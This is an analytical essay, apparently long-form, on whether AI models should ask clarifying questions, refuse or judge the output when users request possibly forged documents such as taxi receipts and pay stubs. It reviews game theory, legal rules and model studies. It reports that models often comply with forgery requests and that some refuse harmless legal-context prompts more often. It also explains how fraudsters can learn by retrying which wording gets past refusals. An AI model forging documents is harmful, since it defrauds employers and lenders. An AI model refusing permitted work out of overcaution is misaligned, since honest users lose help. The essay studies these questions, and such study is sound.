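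Critics of screening questions can cite this result as proof that AI makes dishonesty easier. It also supports asking, because a question removes some of the vagueness. The man who asks for a taxi receipt is like a participant who set the dial, in that he hasn't had to spell out the false part. A question about the ride makes him do so. If the gap between 15% and 75% carried over to receipts, even partly, the question would stop far more than 15% of unprepared fraudsters. It probably doesn't carry over in full. Some participants may have seen setting a dial to profit as a legitimate instruction in a game, and writing out a false rule for six numbers takes more deliberate effort than typing "last Tuesday".

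In a further experiment, participants gave ordinary written instructions, as people do with assistants. About a quarter of the 390 participants said they asked for some cheating, and Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that they asked machines for more of it than they asked humans. That makes the gap between people and machines in the coin experiment look less general. The bigger difference was in how the helpers responded. About half of the human helpers refused to cheat fully when told to, even though refusing lost them money, while the AI models overwhelmingly obeyed. Those models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. Strongly worded prohibitions reduced the models' compliance.

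Together, the experiments make it likely that a question deters some unprepared fraudsters. Even the people who used the web form claimed only about a quarter of what they could have gained by lying. A failure rate above 15% among people with no answer ready is quite believable, but it rests on analogy, since the participants hadn't come looking for a false document. None of the experiments gives any reason to think prepared fraudsters would hesitate.

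### Who is to blame for a false answer

If a user lies to get a document, it seems natural to blame them. A locksmith who asks a customer whether the house is hers and gets a convincing yes has behaved better than one who opens any door on request. By the same reasoning, an assistant that asks and relies on the answer has done what it reasonably could.

AI developers accept that their models have to act on claims they can't check. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic wants the model to be helpful to users and to society while avoiding actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". According to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, one example is a user who asks which household chemicals combine to make a dangerous gas. The model should assume good intent and help, since the question is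 ambiguous and could well come from someone who wants to avoid an accident.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the first version, from May 2024, OpenAI accepted that some users would misstate their purpose to get low-risk information about petty crime. It classed this as misuse by the human rather than misbehaviour by the model, and left it to its usage policies, which allow it to act against the user's account.

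Both examples concern information, which someone with good intentions can use harmlessly. A receipt in the taxi firm's name is false even if the employee means well, so assuming good intent doesn't settle whether to make it.

Shifting the blame also doesn't directly reduce the employer's losses. If the ride never happened, the finance department loses forty pounds whether the employee lied to the assistant or the assistant never asked. Under the break-even rule, shifting the blame could even increase those losses. Suppose the assistant's developer counts only half the harm because a lying user bears the rest of the blame. With harm at 2.5 times the benefit instead of five, the assistant helps at any chance of fraud below about 29%, up from 17%. The employer still loses the same amount on each false claim, but the assistant now helps with more of them.

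Blame could still protect the employer indirectly, by deterring people. A false answer leaves a written record, and a lie about the taxi ride might help to prove the intention that English forgery law requires. The developer could also close the account. But this only deters a fraudster who expects somebody to discover the fraud and look at the conversation, and an employer who pays a forty-pound claim without noticing anything won't do either.

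A developer who feels protected by the user's answer may also stop caring whether the question works. A tick-box labelled "Is this for a lawful purpose?" shifts blame to the user as effectively as a careful question would, but gives the assistant almost nothing to judge by.

### The lawyer's duty to inquire

Lawyers have the same problem with clients, and their professional rules treat asking as part of reasonable care. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of conduct for US lawyers and formal opinions on applying them. The rules forbid a lawyer to help a client with conduct the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent. Read narrowly, this would reward a lawyer who avoids learning what the client is doing.

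Under Formal Opinion 491, from 2020, a lawyer must inquire further if the facts they already have make it highly probable that a client wants help with a crime or fraud. A lawyer who deliberately avoids asking can count as knowing about it. If the client won't supply the information, the lawyer must turn down the work or withdraw.

Formal Opinion 513, from 2024, applies more widely. It explains a 2023 change to the ABA's model rules that requires lawyers to look into the facts and circumstances of every representation before accepting it, and to keep doing so as things change. The depth of the inquiry should match the risk, so a large transfer of money for a stranger through several countries needs far more scrutiny than a simple matter for a familiar client.

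Both opinions support asking questions, but not the same questions of everyone. The duty in Opinion 491 begins at a high probability of wrongdoing, and at a base rate of 10%, a bare request for a taxi receipt falls far below that threshold. Opinion 513 would justify a light inquiry for the receipt and a closer one for a bank statement with a changed balance.

Lawyers can also do more with the answers. They usually know who the client is, can ask for papers and check them, and have time to think. They may lose their licence if they are careless. A client who gives a poor answer can't return to the same firm five minutes later as a stranger with a better one. An assistant gets a sentence or two of text from someone it often can't identify. A lawyer's inquiry includes some checking of the reply, which is harder than asking, and an assistant that only asks leaves it out.

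### When the user doesn't answer

Opinion 491 treats a refusal to answer as a reason to stop. An assistant can adopt the same rule, which may be the most practical argument for asking. If the assistant waits for an answer before making the document, a user who leaves without answering doesn't get it, and the assistant doesn't have to accuse him or even decide whether he is dishonest.

Evasive answers can also be informative. Warwick Business School points out in advice to managers that evasion is easier to spot when everyone expects a direct answer. An employee who asks for a receipt without mentioning who will read it has done nothing odd, but if someone asks him who will read it and he talks about the layout instead, the omission stands out.

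Leaving without answering is stronger evidence of fraud when fewer honest users do it. Suppose 20 of the 100 fraudsters leave when the assistant asks its question, along with 27 of the 900 honest users. The likelihood ratio of leaving is 0.20/0.03, or about 6.7, and 43% of those who leave are fraudulent. If the question is tedious or offensive and 90 honest users leave, the ratio drops to 2 and only 18% of those who leave are fraudulent. Long questionnaires therefore drive away more honest users and make leaving weaker evidence of fraud.

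A fraudster who leaves without answering also loses very little if he can open a new conversation. The assistant may not remember the old one, and he now knows which details to include. His leaving protects the employer only if he gives up for good.

### What asking costs honest users

Whether these drawbacks matter depends on what the assistant would otherwise have done. A question is an improvement for a payroll clerk the assistant would have flatly refused, but only a nuisance for a passenger it would have helped straight away.

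The receipt example gives a rough limit on how much of a burden answering can be for honest users. With harm at five times the benefit, asking produced a net result of 505 and helping everyone produced 400. The difference of 105, spread over 900 honest users, is about 12% of the benefit each gets from the document. If the average burden on them is greater than that, the assistant should help without asking. But if it would otherwise refuse everybody, for a net result of zero, asking is better until the burden reaches about 56% of the benefit.

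Delay alone rarely comes near 12%. Someone who wants a forty-pound fare back can type a date in a few seconds. The delay grows when the assistant asks five questions in turn, or when an office worker preparing fifty similar documents has to explain each one.

A question that implies an accusation can do more harm. In one of the experiments by Minson and colleagues, people thought worse of someone who asked assertive questions about uncommon behaviour. Fraud is presumably uncommon among people who ask for receipts, so a pointed question about it risks the same reaction. The wording therefore matters, and the assistant can at least ask everybody in the same situation, so that nobody has to wonder why they were singled out.

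A truthful answer may also reveal private facts. The lost taxi receipt might be for a trip to a cancer clinic, and the late note of a conversation might be for a complaint against a manager. The assistant doesn't need the diagnosis, but a nervous user may offer it to sound convincing, and the developer may store it. Minson and colleagues mention earlier work in which asking people directly about unethical behaviour made them more worried about privacy and less forthcoming. Honest users with this worry may hold back details that would clear them. An assistant can reduce these risks by asking who will receive the document and whether they will know how it was made, because users can usually answer without revealing anything intimate.

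There is little direct evidence on how users feel about screening questions, and the nearest study is about refusals. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, gave 480 people in the United States a request and either an innocent or a malicious motive, and showed them one of five kinds of response. Across 3,840 evaluations, participants liked full help best and flat refusals least. Among the refusals, they preferred partial compliance, in which the model gives general information but nothing the user could act on. It lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction by less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

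Whether the response matched participants' expectations explained most of their reactions, and the motive explained almost nothing. An honest user might therefore accept a question if he expects one, as people do at a bank counter, but resent it if he expected a finished receipt. This is a guess, because the researchers didn't test clarifying questions. They used single, prewritten exchanges and couldn't confirm that participants stayed in their assigned roles.

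Partial compliance, the most popular kind of refusal in the study, also suits documents badly. Half a receipt is useless, and the study's version was deliberately vague and did not include an open refusal. An assistant could instead be open about giving only partial help. While it waits for the passenger to answer its question, it can mention that the taxi firm may be able to issue a duplicate.

The burden falls most heavily on people who explain themselves poorly, perhaps because they are writing in a second language, have trouble with reading, or are tired and curt. CarryOnBench gives a hint of how models treat them. Compared with a model's average reply, replies to users who pushed back covered 7.1 percentage points less of the checklist, and replies to users who wrote only a brief acknowledgement such as "okay" covered 16.1 points less. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as models penalising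 people who disengage. Much of it may instead be because a reply to "okay" naturally contains little new information. But that doesn't explain the drop after a complaint as well, and an honest person who has just had to justify himself is quite likely to complain.

An average false-refusal rate can hide a much higher rate among honest users who explain themselves badly. Suppose 100 of the 900 honest users explain themselves badly and 25% of them fail the question, compared with 2.5% of the other 800. The assistant still turns away 45 honest people, the same 5% as in the original example, but 25 of them come from that group of 100. Asking again in simpler words before refusing would let some of them pass, but it would also give a fraudster who failed the first time a second try.

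## The case against asking: the question reveals the wanted answer

A man who never took a taxi can type the same date, fare and reason as a man who did. Sceptics expect him to, since he wants the receipt just as much. If both give the answer that gets them the receipt, it doesn't help the assistant tell them apart. If the dishonest man didn't already know what to say, he may learn it from the question.

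### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call this kind of answer cheap talk, because a false answer is as easy to give as a true one and the listener can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) set out the standard model. A sender tells a receiver something about a fact that only the sender knows, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. When their interests partly conflict, the sender gives only a rough range that contains the truth. The more similar their interests are, the more the receiver can learn.

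In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) describe a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability when the firm hiring her doesn't. The firm has a demanding job and an undemanding one. If Sally would enjoy the demanding job only if she were good enough for it, she has no reason to lie, and the firm can ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim to be able either way, and the firm will learn nothing from her claim. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, gives the general rule that no equilibrium is informative if the sender always wants the receiver to choose the same one of two actions. In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

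Requests for receipts resemble the version in which Sally always wants the better-paid job. Suppose the assistant helps with probability h(m) after hearing answer m. It can't see who is honest, so h(m) is the same for everyone who gives that answer. Honest users and fraudsters both want the receipt, so they all pick the answer with the highest h(m). If only one answer has the highest value, everyone gives it, and its likelihood ratio is 1. So if the odds of fraud were 1 to 9 before the question, they are still 1 to 9 afterwards.

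Once fraudsters have learned which answer is wanted, the assistant should ignore the answer and decide as if it had never asked. Trusting the answer can do more harm than refusing everyone. Suppose 900 honest users and 100 fraudsters want bank statements, and helping a fraudster does twenty times as much harm as helping an honest user does good. Without asking, the assistant should refuse them all, for a net result of zero. If it asks and trusts the answers, it might help 855 honest users and 98 fraudsters, for a net result of −1,105 (855 − 20 × 98).

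Asking more questions doesn't solve the problem if honest users and fraudsters both want only the document. A fraudster who copies an honest user's answers throughout is at least as likely to get it. This is true despite the finding in *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message, even when only one side has private information.

Fixing the assistant's rule in advance wouldn't help a developer separate fraudsters from honest users, because a fraudster can copy an honest user's answers under any rule that depends only on the answers. This is true even though, as Wolitzky points out, a receiver who can commit to a rule can bring about more outcomes than one who can't.

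### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on three assumptions, any of which can be false: that lying has no downside, that fraudsters know the wanted answer, and that honest and dishonest users want the same document.

In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) assumes that lying has a cost. He says this might be because an audit may expose the lie, falsifying evidence takes effort, or people dislike lying. The sender in his model wants to seem a higher type than he is, as when a manager wants the firm's profits to look larger. Lying costs make the sender's claims partly informative. Almost everyone exaggerates, but low types still reveal their type through their claims. However high the cost of lying, some of the highest types still make the same top claims.

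A screening question leaves less room for mild exaggeration, since an answer either gets the document or doesn't. In the simplest model, a fraudster lies if he values the document more than avoiding the lie. An employee who would pay fifty pounds to avoid telling a lie won't tell one to claim a forty-pound fare. If a fifth of unprepared fraudsters feel like this, a fifth fail the question, so the answer provides some information. The die-rolling experiments suggest that such people exist, although the stakes mattered less in those experiments than this model would predict.

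Whether a fraudster knows the wanted answer depends on the question. If the assistant asks whether the taxi ride happened, a fraudster will know to say yes. If it asks whether the finance department will know who made the receipt, a fraudster may not see why that matters. But an honest passenger may not see why either, so a question obscure enough to catch unprepared fraudsters will probably catch some honest users too.

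The assumption that everyone wants the same product is false for some requests. A trainer can use a receipt with "specimen" printed across it, but someone claiming back a fare can't. If different answers led to different documents, honest and dishonest users might have reason to answer differently, as Sally does when the demanding job would suit her only if she had the ability to do it.

An answer also stops being cheap talk if somebody can check it. Wolitzky contrasts cheap talk with verifiable information, where the truth limits what a sender can say. A passenger who took the taxi may have a booking email from the firm, which someone who didn't take it would have to forge.

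### What a fraudster learns from the question

A fraudster who is flatly refused learns only that his request failed, not whether the problem was the type of document, the amount, or something he mentioned. If he requests a receipt and the assistant first asks who will read it, he learns that the decision depends on the reader. If he answers badly, he can open a new conversation and supply a better answer from the start. His new request may look more innocent than most honest ones, because few honest people explain who will read a receipt before anyone asks.

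An honest payroll clerk needs to know what the assistant is looking for, but any hint clear enough to help her would also help a fraudster. An assistant that explains its refusals has the same problem, even if it never asks a question.

Repetition helps a fraudster even if he learns nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

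1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A fraudster with a 50% chance per attempt has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.5³). Learning between attempts raises the chance further. With a 20% chance per attempt, he has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in three. If what he learns raises his chance to 50% on the second attempt and 80% on the third, that figure rises to 92%.

In the receipt example, retries can cancel the benefit of asking. The question has to stop more than nine frauds to be worth asking, and on the first attempt it stops 30. If every fraudster who fails tries once more, 15 still fail, which is enough. If those 15 try a third time, only seven or eight still fail, and the assistant would do better to help everyone without asking.

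That calculation assumes that honest users never try again. If they were as persistent as the fraudsters, nearly all of them would eventually pass, and the question would still be worth asking unless answering it was a real burden. But honest users may well give up sooner, because a passenger who feels insulted can ask the taxi firm for a duplicate and someone who never took the taxi can't.

### How models react to stated reasons

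In *How Firm Are AI Models' Ethical Boundaries?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reason a user gives changes what a model does with a document. In October 2026, they asked 15 models to raise the gross pay on a pay stub from $3,250 to $5,850. One version of the request said the change was for a loan, another gave no purpose, and a third said it corrected an error. Each model received each version ten times. The models had simulated tools for listing, reading and editing files, so an attempt to edit the pay stub returned a success message but changed nothing.

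The researchers counted editing calls, meaning instructions to the editing tool to insert the new amount. They could observe the outcome in 445 of the 450 planned trials. The other five involved a Mistral model that had reached its usage limit.

| Model | Loan purpose stated | No purpose given | Error correction described |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 models | 21 of 149 (14.1%) | 49 of 148 (33.1%) | 98 of 148 (66.2%) |
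| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Spark 1.3, each | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused every request that mentioned a loan and tried to make the edit in all twenty other trials. Two of Anthropic's Claude models and Meta's Muse Spark never tried. Five of the 15 models tried to make the edit only when the request described an error. Llama, by contrast, made fewer editing calls when the request sounded more innocent.

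In one refusal, Astra said the problem was misrepresenting income on a loan application. A sceptic would point out that anyone reading that reply would know which detail to leave out next time.

Astra may have had a harmless reason to act, though. The file had a notice calling it a placeholder test document, and the employer's name was "Example Corp". Astra opened the file in all twenty trials where it tried to edit it, and in none of the ten where it refused. One of its replies called the pay stub a placeholder. In one trial, Claude Sonnet gave the notice as its reason for editing. Claude Opus also mentioned the notice in one reply, but it declined to edit the file and offered to make a new, clearly marked sample.

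Ren and colleagues also didn't specify the user's true intention. Employers do misprint pay stubs, and in one trial Muse Spark told the user to ask payroll for a corrected one, which is sensible advice for an employee. But the user might have been the payroll clerk, and the study included no clearly authorised request. Without honest requests for comparison, its results can't be used to calculate d′. The three models that never edited may be good at recognising fraud, or they may refuse every request of this kind.

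The three versions of the request differed in grammar and in how clearly they identified the document, as well as in the reason given, so the reason may explain only part of the gap between 14.1% and 66.2%. Each model also had only ten trials per version, and even zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 28%. According to the paper, its authors are affiliated with Scam.ai and Trustable.ai. Both companies work on detecting fakes, including forged documents, so they have a commercial interest in showing that models will forge pay stubs.

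The study's main limit here is that it didn't test models' clarifying questions. The researchers sent a complete request and recorded what the model did. If a model asked a clarifying question and made no edit, they counted the trial as having no editing call, just like a refusal. The study is decent evidence that stated reasons affect what some models do, but it doesn't show that questions teach people which reasons to state.

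Its results also cast doubt on the figure of 87.5% for three attempts. In 23 of the 45 combinations of model and version, none of the ten trials produced an editing call, and in several others all ten did. If half of all assistants always help with a certain request and the other half never do, the average success rate is 50%, but the chance of success with one assistant is still only 50% after three identical attempts. A fraudster would do better to change his wording or his assistant. Either is cheap, since the study's 480 attempts, including repeats after technical errors, cost $2.66 in total, or about half a cent each.

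### Changing one feature at a time

In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026) ran a better-controlled test with requests about research. In one example, a user wants a methods section shortened in a way that leaves out something readers need to know. They had an AI model rewrite such requests, changing one feature and keeping the misconduct the same. They then checked the rewrites, kept 116, and compared how eight models responded to the original and rewritten versions.

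Stating the user's personal motive raised refusals from 55% to 63%, and stating the facts that the document would hide or misrepresent raised them from 49% to 65%. Replacing the goal of misleading others with the more innocent goal of improving the document made no clear difference. Refusals went from 44% to 41%, but this comparison used only 13 rewrites, and the margin of error runs from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 6.

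These effects are smaller than the differences in the pay-stub study, but they are more trustworthy estimates of a single feature's effect. They only partly support the sceptics. A dishonest user gains by leaving out incriminating facts but may gain little by adding an innocent purpose. Supporters of asking can also cite this result, because a user who is asked about the missing facts can no longer simply leave them out.

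Sceptics also use this study to argue that a model may not need to ask the user about a problem it can already identify. When Meguimtsop and Acuna asked the models whether a request involved misconduct, the models flagged 91% of the most covert misconduct requests, though they also wrongly flagged about a quarter of the legitimate ones. Yet when asked to carry out those covert requests, they refused only 33% of them.

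The researchers then gave the models ten principles of research integrity and told them not to help anyone violate them. Refusals of misconduct requests rose from 58% to 86%, and refusals of legitimate requests rose from 2% to 4%. These rates imply that discriminability (d′) rose from about 2.3 to 2.8, so the models became both stricter and better at telling the two kinds of request apart. They did this without asking users any questions, which could have shown dishonest users what to say.

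### When an innocent claim backfires

The cheap-talk argument assumes that some claim will persuade a model to help. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, found that respectable claims can make models less likely to help. They gave four small models 1,000 harmless English prompts on sensitive topics such as violence and illegal activity. They then added a claim, which the models could not check, that the user was a defence lawyer or legal counsel for a national supreme court.

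Adding the supreme-court claim raised refusals from 7.3% to 13.2% for Llama 3.1, from 10.7% to 21.8% for Gemma 4, and from 5.6% to 12.2% for Apertus. Qwen 3 hardly changed, from 2.2% to 2.6%. The researchers also tested 1,652 paragraphs from real Swiss criminal judgments. In English, Llama's refusals rose from 18.8% to 69.0%, while Gemma and Qwen refused almost nothing with or without the claim. Kucherenko and colleagues suggest that harmless prompts on these topics already resemble what the models learned to refuse, and that the claim makes them similar enough to be refused.

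This is evidence against the assumption that fraudsters know which claims will get an assistant to help. But every prompt was harmless, so the study shows honest professionals losing help when they say who they are, not fraudsters failing. The models were also far smaller than the leading chat assistants, and the claims came at the start of a request, not in reply to a question. A fraudster whose claim backfired could leave it out next time, whereas an honest lawyer might not suspect that mentioning her job was the problem.

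Larger models vary as well. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 50 computer-security tasks, with and without an unverified explanation such as coursework or a job in a security team. Three models barely changed. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every risky request with or without an explanation, but the explanations reduced its help with safe requests from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra became more permissive, refusing 54.5% of risky requests without an explanation and between 20.8% and 50.6% with one. In the main part of the study, the companies' automatic filters produced almost all the refusals by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so these differences may reflect the filters more than the models themselves.

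If assistants react so differently, a fraudster can't easily guess which explanation will work on a particular one, so he is more likely to fail at first. But a clarifying question also becomes more useful to him, because he learns something from it that he couldn't easily have guessed.

### Fraudsters who give up

Farrell and Rabin assume that Sally lies whenever it benefits her, but they acknowledge that real people lie less than game theory suggests. Supporters of asking can therefore accept that the cheap-talk argument applies to prepared fraudsters and still expect to stop some unprepared ones, who will be reluctant to invent a ride or won't think of a plausible answer.

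The share of unprepared fraudsters who have to fail depends on whether they come back. In the receipt example, more than 15% have to fail and leave for good. If those who fail make up to three attempts, with the same chance of failing each time, more than about 53% have to fail at each attempt (0.53³ is about 0.15).

The 15% figure applies to people who leave because they don't want to lie, since they are unlikely to change their minds five minutes later, while the 53% figure applies to people who merely gave a poor answer. If the question also showed this second group what a good answer is, they will fail less often on later attempts, so more than 53% would have to fail on the first.

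## The case for judging the document and not the person

Supporters of an output-based rule want the assistant to judge a document by what could happen once somebody relies on it. If the assistant ignores users' answers to clarifying questions, a fraudster gains nothing by copying an honest user's answers. A receipt in a taxi firm's name will mislead the finance department whoever sends it. The assistant should therefore decline to make it whether or not the user took the taxi, and offer the same truthful alternative in both cases.

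When the assistant refuses because of the document itself, it doesn't accuse anyone, because everybody who asks for that document gets the same reply. It can also explain the refusal in full, since the explanation doesn't hint at what someone could say to get a different result.

But honest users don't get the document they asked for. In the example with 1,000 receipt requests and harm at five times the benefit, asking one question gave a net result of 505 before fraudsters learned the answer. Suppose the assistant instead gives everyone a truthful note of the expense, and the 100 fraudsters have no use for it. The note then does better than the question if it is worth more than about 56% as much to an honest user as the receipt (505 ÷ 900). If a fifth of the fraudsters put a false ride in the note and get paid anyway, that threshold rises to about 67%. The note may easily be worth that much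 if the employer accepts signed notes for small fares, but it is worth almost nothing if the employer pays only against receipts.

### Grading the answer instead of the user

OpenAI used to train its models to comply or refuse depending on what a request implied about the user's intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic compound from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one with blunter wording.

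For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to safe-completion training, which grades what the model writes. Each practice answer gets a score from 0 to 1 for safety (s) and another from 0 to 1 for helpfulness (h), and the model's reward is

r = h × s

An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering a useful alternative.

In an invented example, a finished receipt in the taxi firm's name scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A curt refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.1. The employee's own note of the fare is safe and fairly useful and earns 0.6, so training would push the model towards the note. But Yuan and colleagues give a safety score of 0 only to severe or definite violations, and intermediate scores to minor ones. If the grader considered a forged forty-pound receipt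 minor and scored it 0.7 for safety, its reward would be 0.7, higher than the note's.

OpenAI also changed its policy on illegal acts. The model used to refuse requests for advice on wrongdoing and requests that closely resembled them. Under the new policy, an answer is unsafe if it gives "meaningful facilitation", which means materially lowering the barrier to a harmful act. It is unclear how this applies to receipts. If the assistant produces a finished forgery, the fraudster only has to send it, but template websites already let him make one quickly, so the assistant arguably lowers the barrier very little.

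Safe completion still takes some account of the user. If someone states a clear intention to do harm, the model should refuse even general information that it would give anyone else. The graders see the request as well as the answer, so a sympathetic request could conceivably raise the answer's safety score.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 Thinking answered safely more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Those models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so a fairer comparison is between two experimental models that OpenAI trained identically except for the safety method. Safe completion made answers to ambiguous prompts safer and had little effect on the safety of other answers, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illegal acts. Human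 reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30%. OpenAI designed the method, the policy and the tests, so independent results would be stronger evidence.

The method suits information better than documents. A model can describe in general terms how car thieves work and leave out the operational detail, but a receipt either names the taxi firm as its issuer or doesn't. For documents, the useful part of the method is redirecting the user to something else.

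### The same argument in cybersecurity

Security researchers face a similar problem when a request could come from either an attacker or a defender. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two users ask a model to search cloud storage for passwords, copy the files and erase the logs. The requests differ only in their opening words, but three leading models refused one and complied with the other.

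Linder and colleagues propose rating a request on its technical substance and ignoring its stated purpose. Their experts rated how much of an attack the model would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise it takes, how much the answer would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests.

Most of these ratings would work for documents too. An assistant that makes a receipt in the taxi firm's name does nearly all of the fraudster's work, but the possible loss is forty pounds. Changing the balance on a bank statement takes about as much work, and the possible loss is a whole loan. Linder and colleagues leave each organisation to decide how much risk to accept, so a permissive developer could allow the receipt, refuse the bank statement, and still follow the framework. People who agree to judge the document and not the person may therefore still disagree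 about which documents to refuse.

The last rating also brings back something like a base rate, since Linder and colleagues treat a request that legitimate users rarely make as a weak sign of malice. But that rate describes everyone who makes the request, so one user can't change it by telling a better story.

The framework's main weakness is that it rates one request at a time. An attacker can split a job into pieces that look harmless separately, and a dishonest user could similarly ask for the innocent parts of a document and assemble them himself. Linder and colleagues say developers also need controls that work across requests. They relied on human experts for their ratings and don't offer an automatic way to produce them.

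### How well models redirect ambiguous requests

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed independent test of safe completion so far, a benchmark of 115 prompt sets. Each set contains a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous one. The researchers gave the prompts to 20 models and sorted the responses to the ambiguous requests by the kind of help provided.

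| Response to the ambiguous request | Share of responses | Unsafe share of those |
|---|---|---|
| General information on the original topic | 22.01% | 58.14% |
| Concrete help with a safer task | 54.18% | 18.65% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 21.60% | 52.06% |

Flat refusals were too rare to include. General information did poorly, according to Uppaal and colleagues, because an abstract answer can still reveal weak points and strategies. In the receipt example, such an answer might give advice on what makes a receipt convincing, which would help a forger. It would be safer to write the employee's own note.

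The wide gap between 18.65% and the other two figures fits the idea that an assistant should change the document instead of making a vaguer version of it. The table doesn't prove that recasting a request makes the response safer, because the models chose how to respond, and the requests they recast may have been easier to answer safely.

The paraphrase results are worse for the output-based view. The models responded safely to all five wordings of the same ambiguous request in only 53.24% of sets, and unsafely to all five in 21.39%. In the remaining 25.37%, the outcome changed with the wording. At least one wording produced an unsafe response in nearly 47% of sets, although the paraphrases kept the same meaning and added no new excuse. Judging the document is meant to keep a user's story from changing the outcome, but this is little use if small changes in wording can still change it.

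Some of these failures occurred even though the model could identify the risk. Uppaal and colleagues took the requests that each model had answered unsafely, showed the model only the request, and asked what kind of response was suitable. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI trained with safe completion, often chose a limited answer or a refusal. The models in the research-misconduct study also flagged more requests than they refused.

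The unsafe rates may also be too low. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the responses. In a check against human ratings, its harm scores for responses to ambiguous requests were about 0.7 points lower on a scale from 0 to 3. The prompts are synthetic, and fraud and deception is only one of the seven kinds of harm they cover.

OpenSafeIntent only partly tests the output-based view. Its designers want models to help fully with the benign version of a request and hold back on the ambiguous one, so a model scores better if it accepts the purpose stated in the prompt. A prepared fraudster would write the benign version. Each conversation is also a single request and response, with the intent already in the wording, so the benchmark can't show whether a clarifying question would have helped.

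### Refusing forgery whatever the reason

Under the strict version of the rule, the degree of harm doesn't matter. The assistant refuses to fabricate any document, no matter how small the sum or how good the reason.

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) rule out help with forgery whatever the reason for it, even though they think models refuse too much. They tested whether models would help people get around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules, and the models declined in 75.4% of cases. They allowed cases involving trespass, lock-picking and tampering with sensors, but excluded any that involved forged documents, fake IDs or altered dates, "regardless of the underlying injustice", and called forgery "a categorical red-line for language models".

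Pattison and colleagues excluded forgery from the test because they wanted refusals that only deference to the rule could explain, and forgery would have given the models another reason to refuse. Their 75.4% figure therefore doesn't measure how often models refuse to forge. The red line is also wrong as a description of current models, since the models in the pay-stub study tried to make the edit in about two thirds of the trials that described an error.

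If the assistant judges only the document, it doesn't have to rely on an account that it can't check and that anyone could copy. But some people have excellent reasons for wanting a false document, such as a refugee with no other way to get papers, and the assistant would have to refuse them too. This would do serious harm in the few cases where the account is true.

The rule is harder to apply to an authorised correction. The payroll clerk's corrected pay stub is genuine and the employee's is false, but the two files can match in every character, so the assistant can't tell them apart by inspecting them. It could refuse all such edits, like the three models that never edited the pay stub, but then it would also refuse the clerk's legitimate request. If it takes her word that she runs the payroll, it is again judging the person's story and not the document.

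The assistant needs information about who the user is, but that information doesn't have to come from what the user types. Linder and colleagues suggest giving more freedom to users whose identity the provider has verified. An employer could similarly put an assistant inside the payroll system, where only staff authorized to issue pay stubs can log in. An unidentified user of a public chatbot could still get help writing to payroll for a correction. This partly returns to judging the person, but a fraudster can't get a login by giving a better answer to a clarifying question.

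With a film prop, the assistant also has to decide how far ahead to consider what the user might do with the document. It can print "specimen" across a receipt for a training slide, but a film crew may need one that looks genuine on camera. Inventing a taxi firm doesn't solve the problem, because under English law a receipt from a firm that never existed can be just as false. A mark outside the part the camera will show might meet the crew's needs and still prevent fraud, but the user can crop it out.

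If the assistant considers everything a user might later turn a document into, it can make hardly anything that looks like a receipt, but if it considers only the file it delivers, adding a mark that takes two seconds to remove is enough to make the document acceptable. The practical test is probably how much work it would take to turn the prop into a usable forgery. That is a matter of degree, so even the strict rule requires the same kind of judgement as OpenAI's facilitation test.

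### Leaving the check to the relying party

Other people agree that the assistant can't judge users by their stories but think it shouldn't be responsible for guarding against forgery. A lender can call the employer, compare several documents and ask the bank for its records, while the assistant has only a few lines of text. A fraudster who fails with one assistant can use another tool, so the lender has to check anyway. If the lender's checks work, the assistant's refusals mostly inconvenience honest people.

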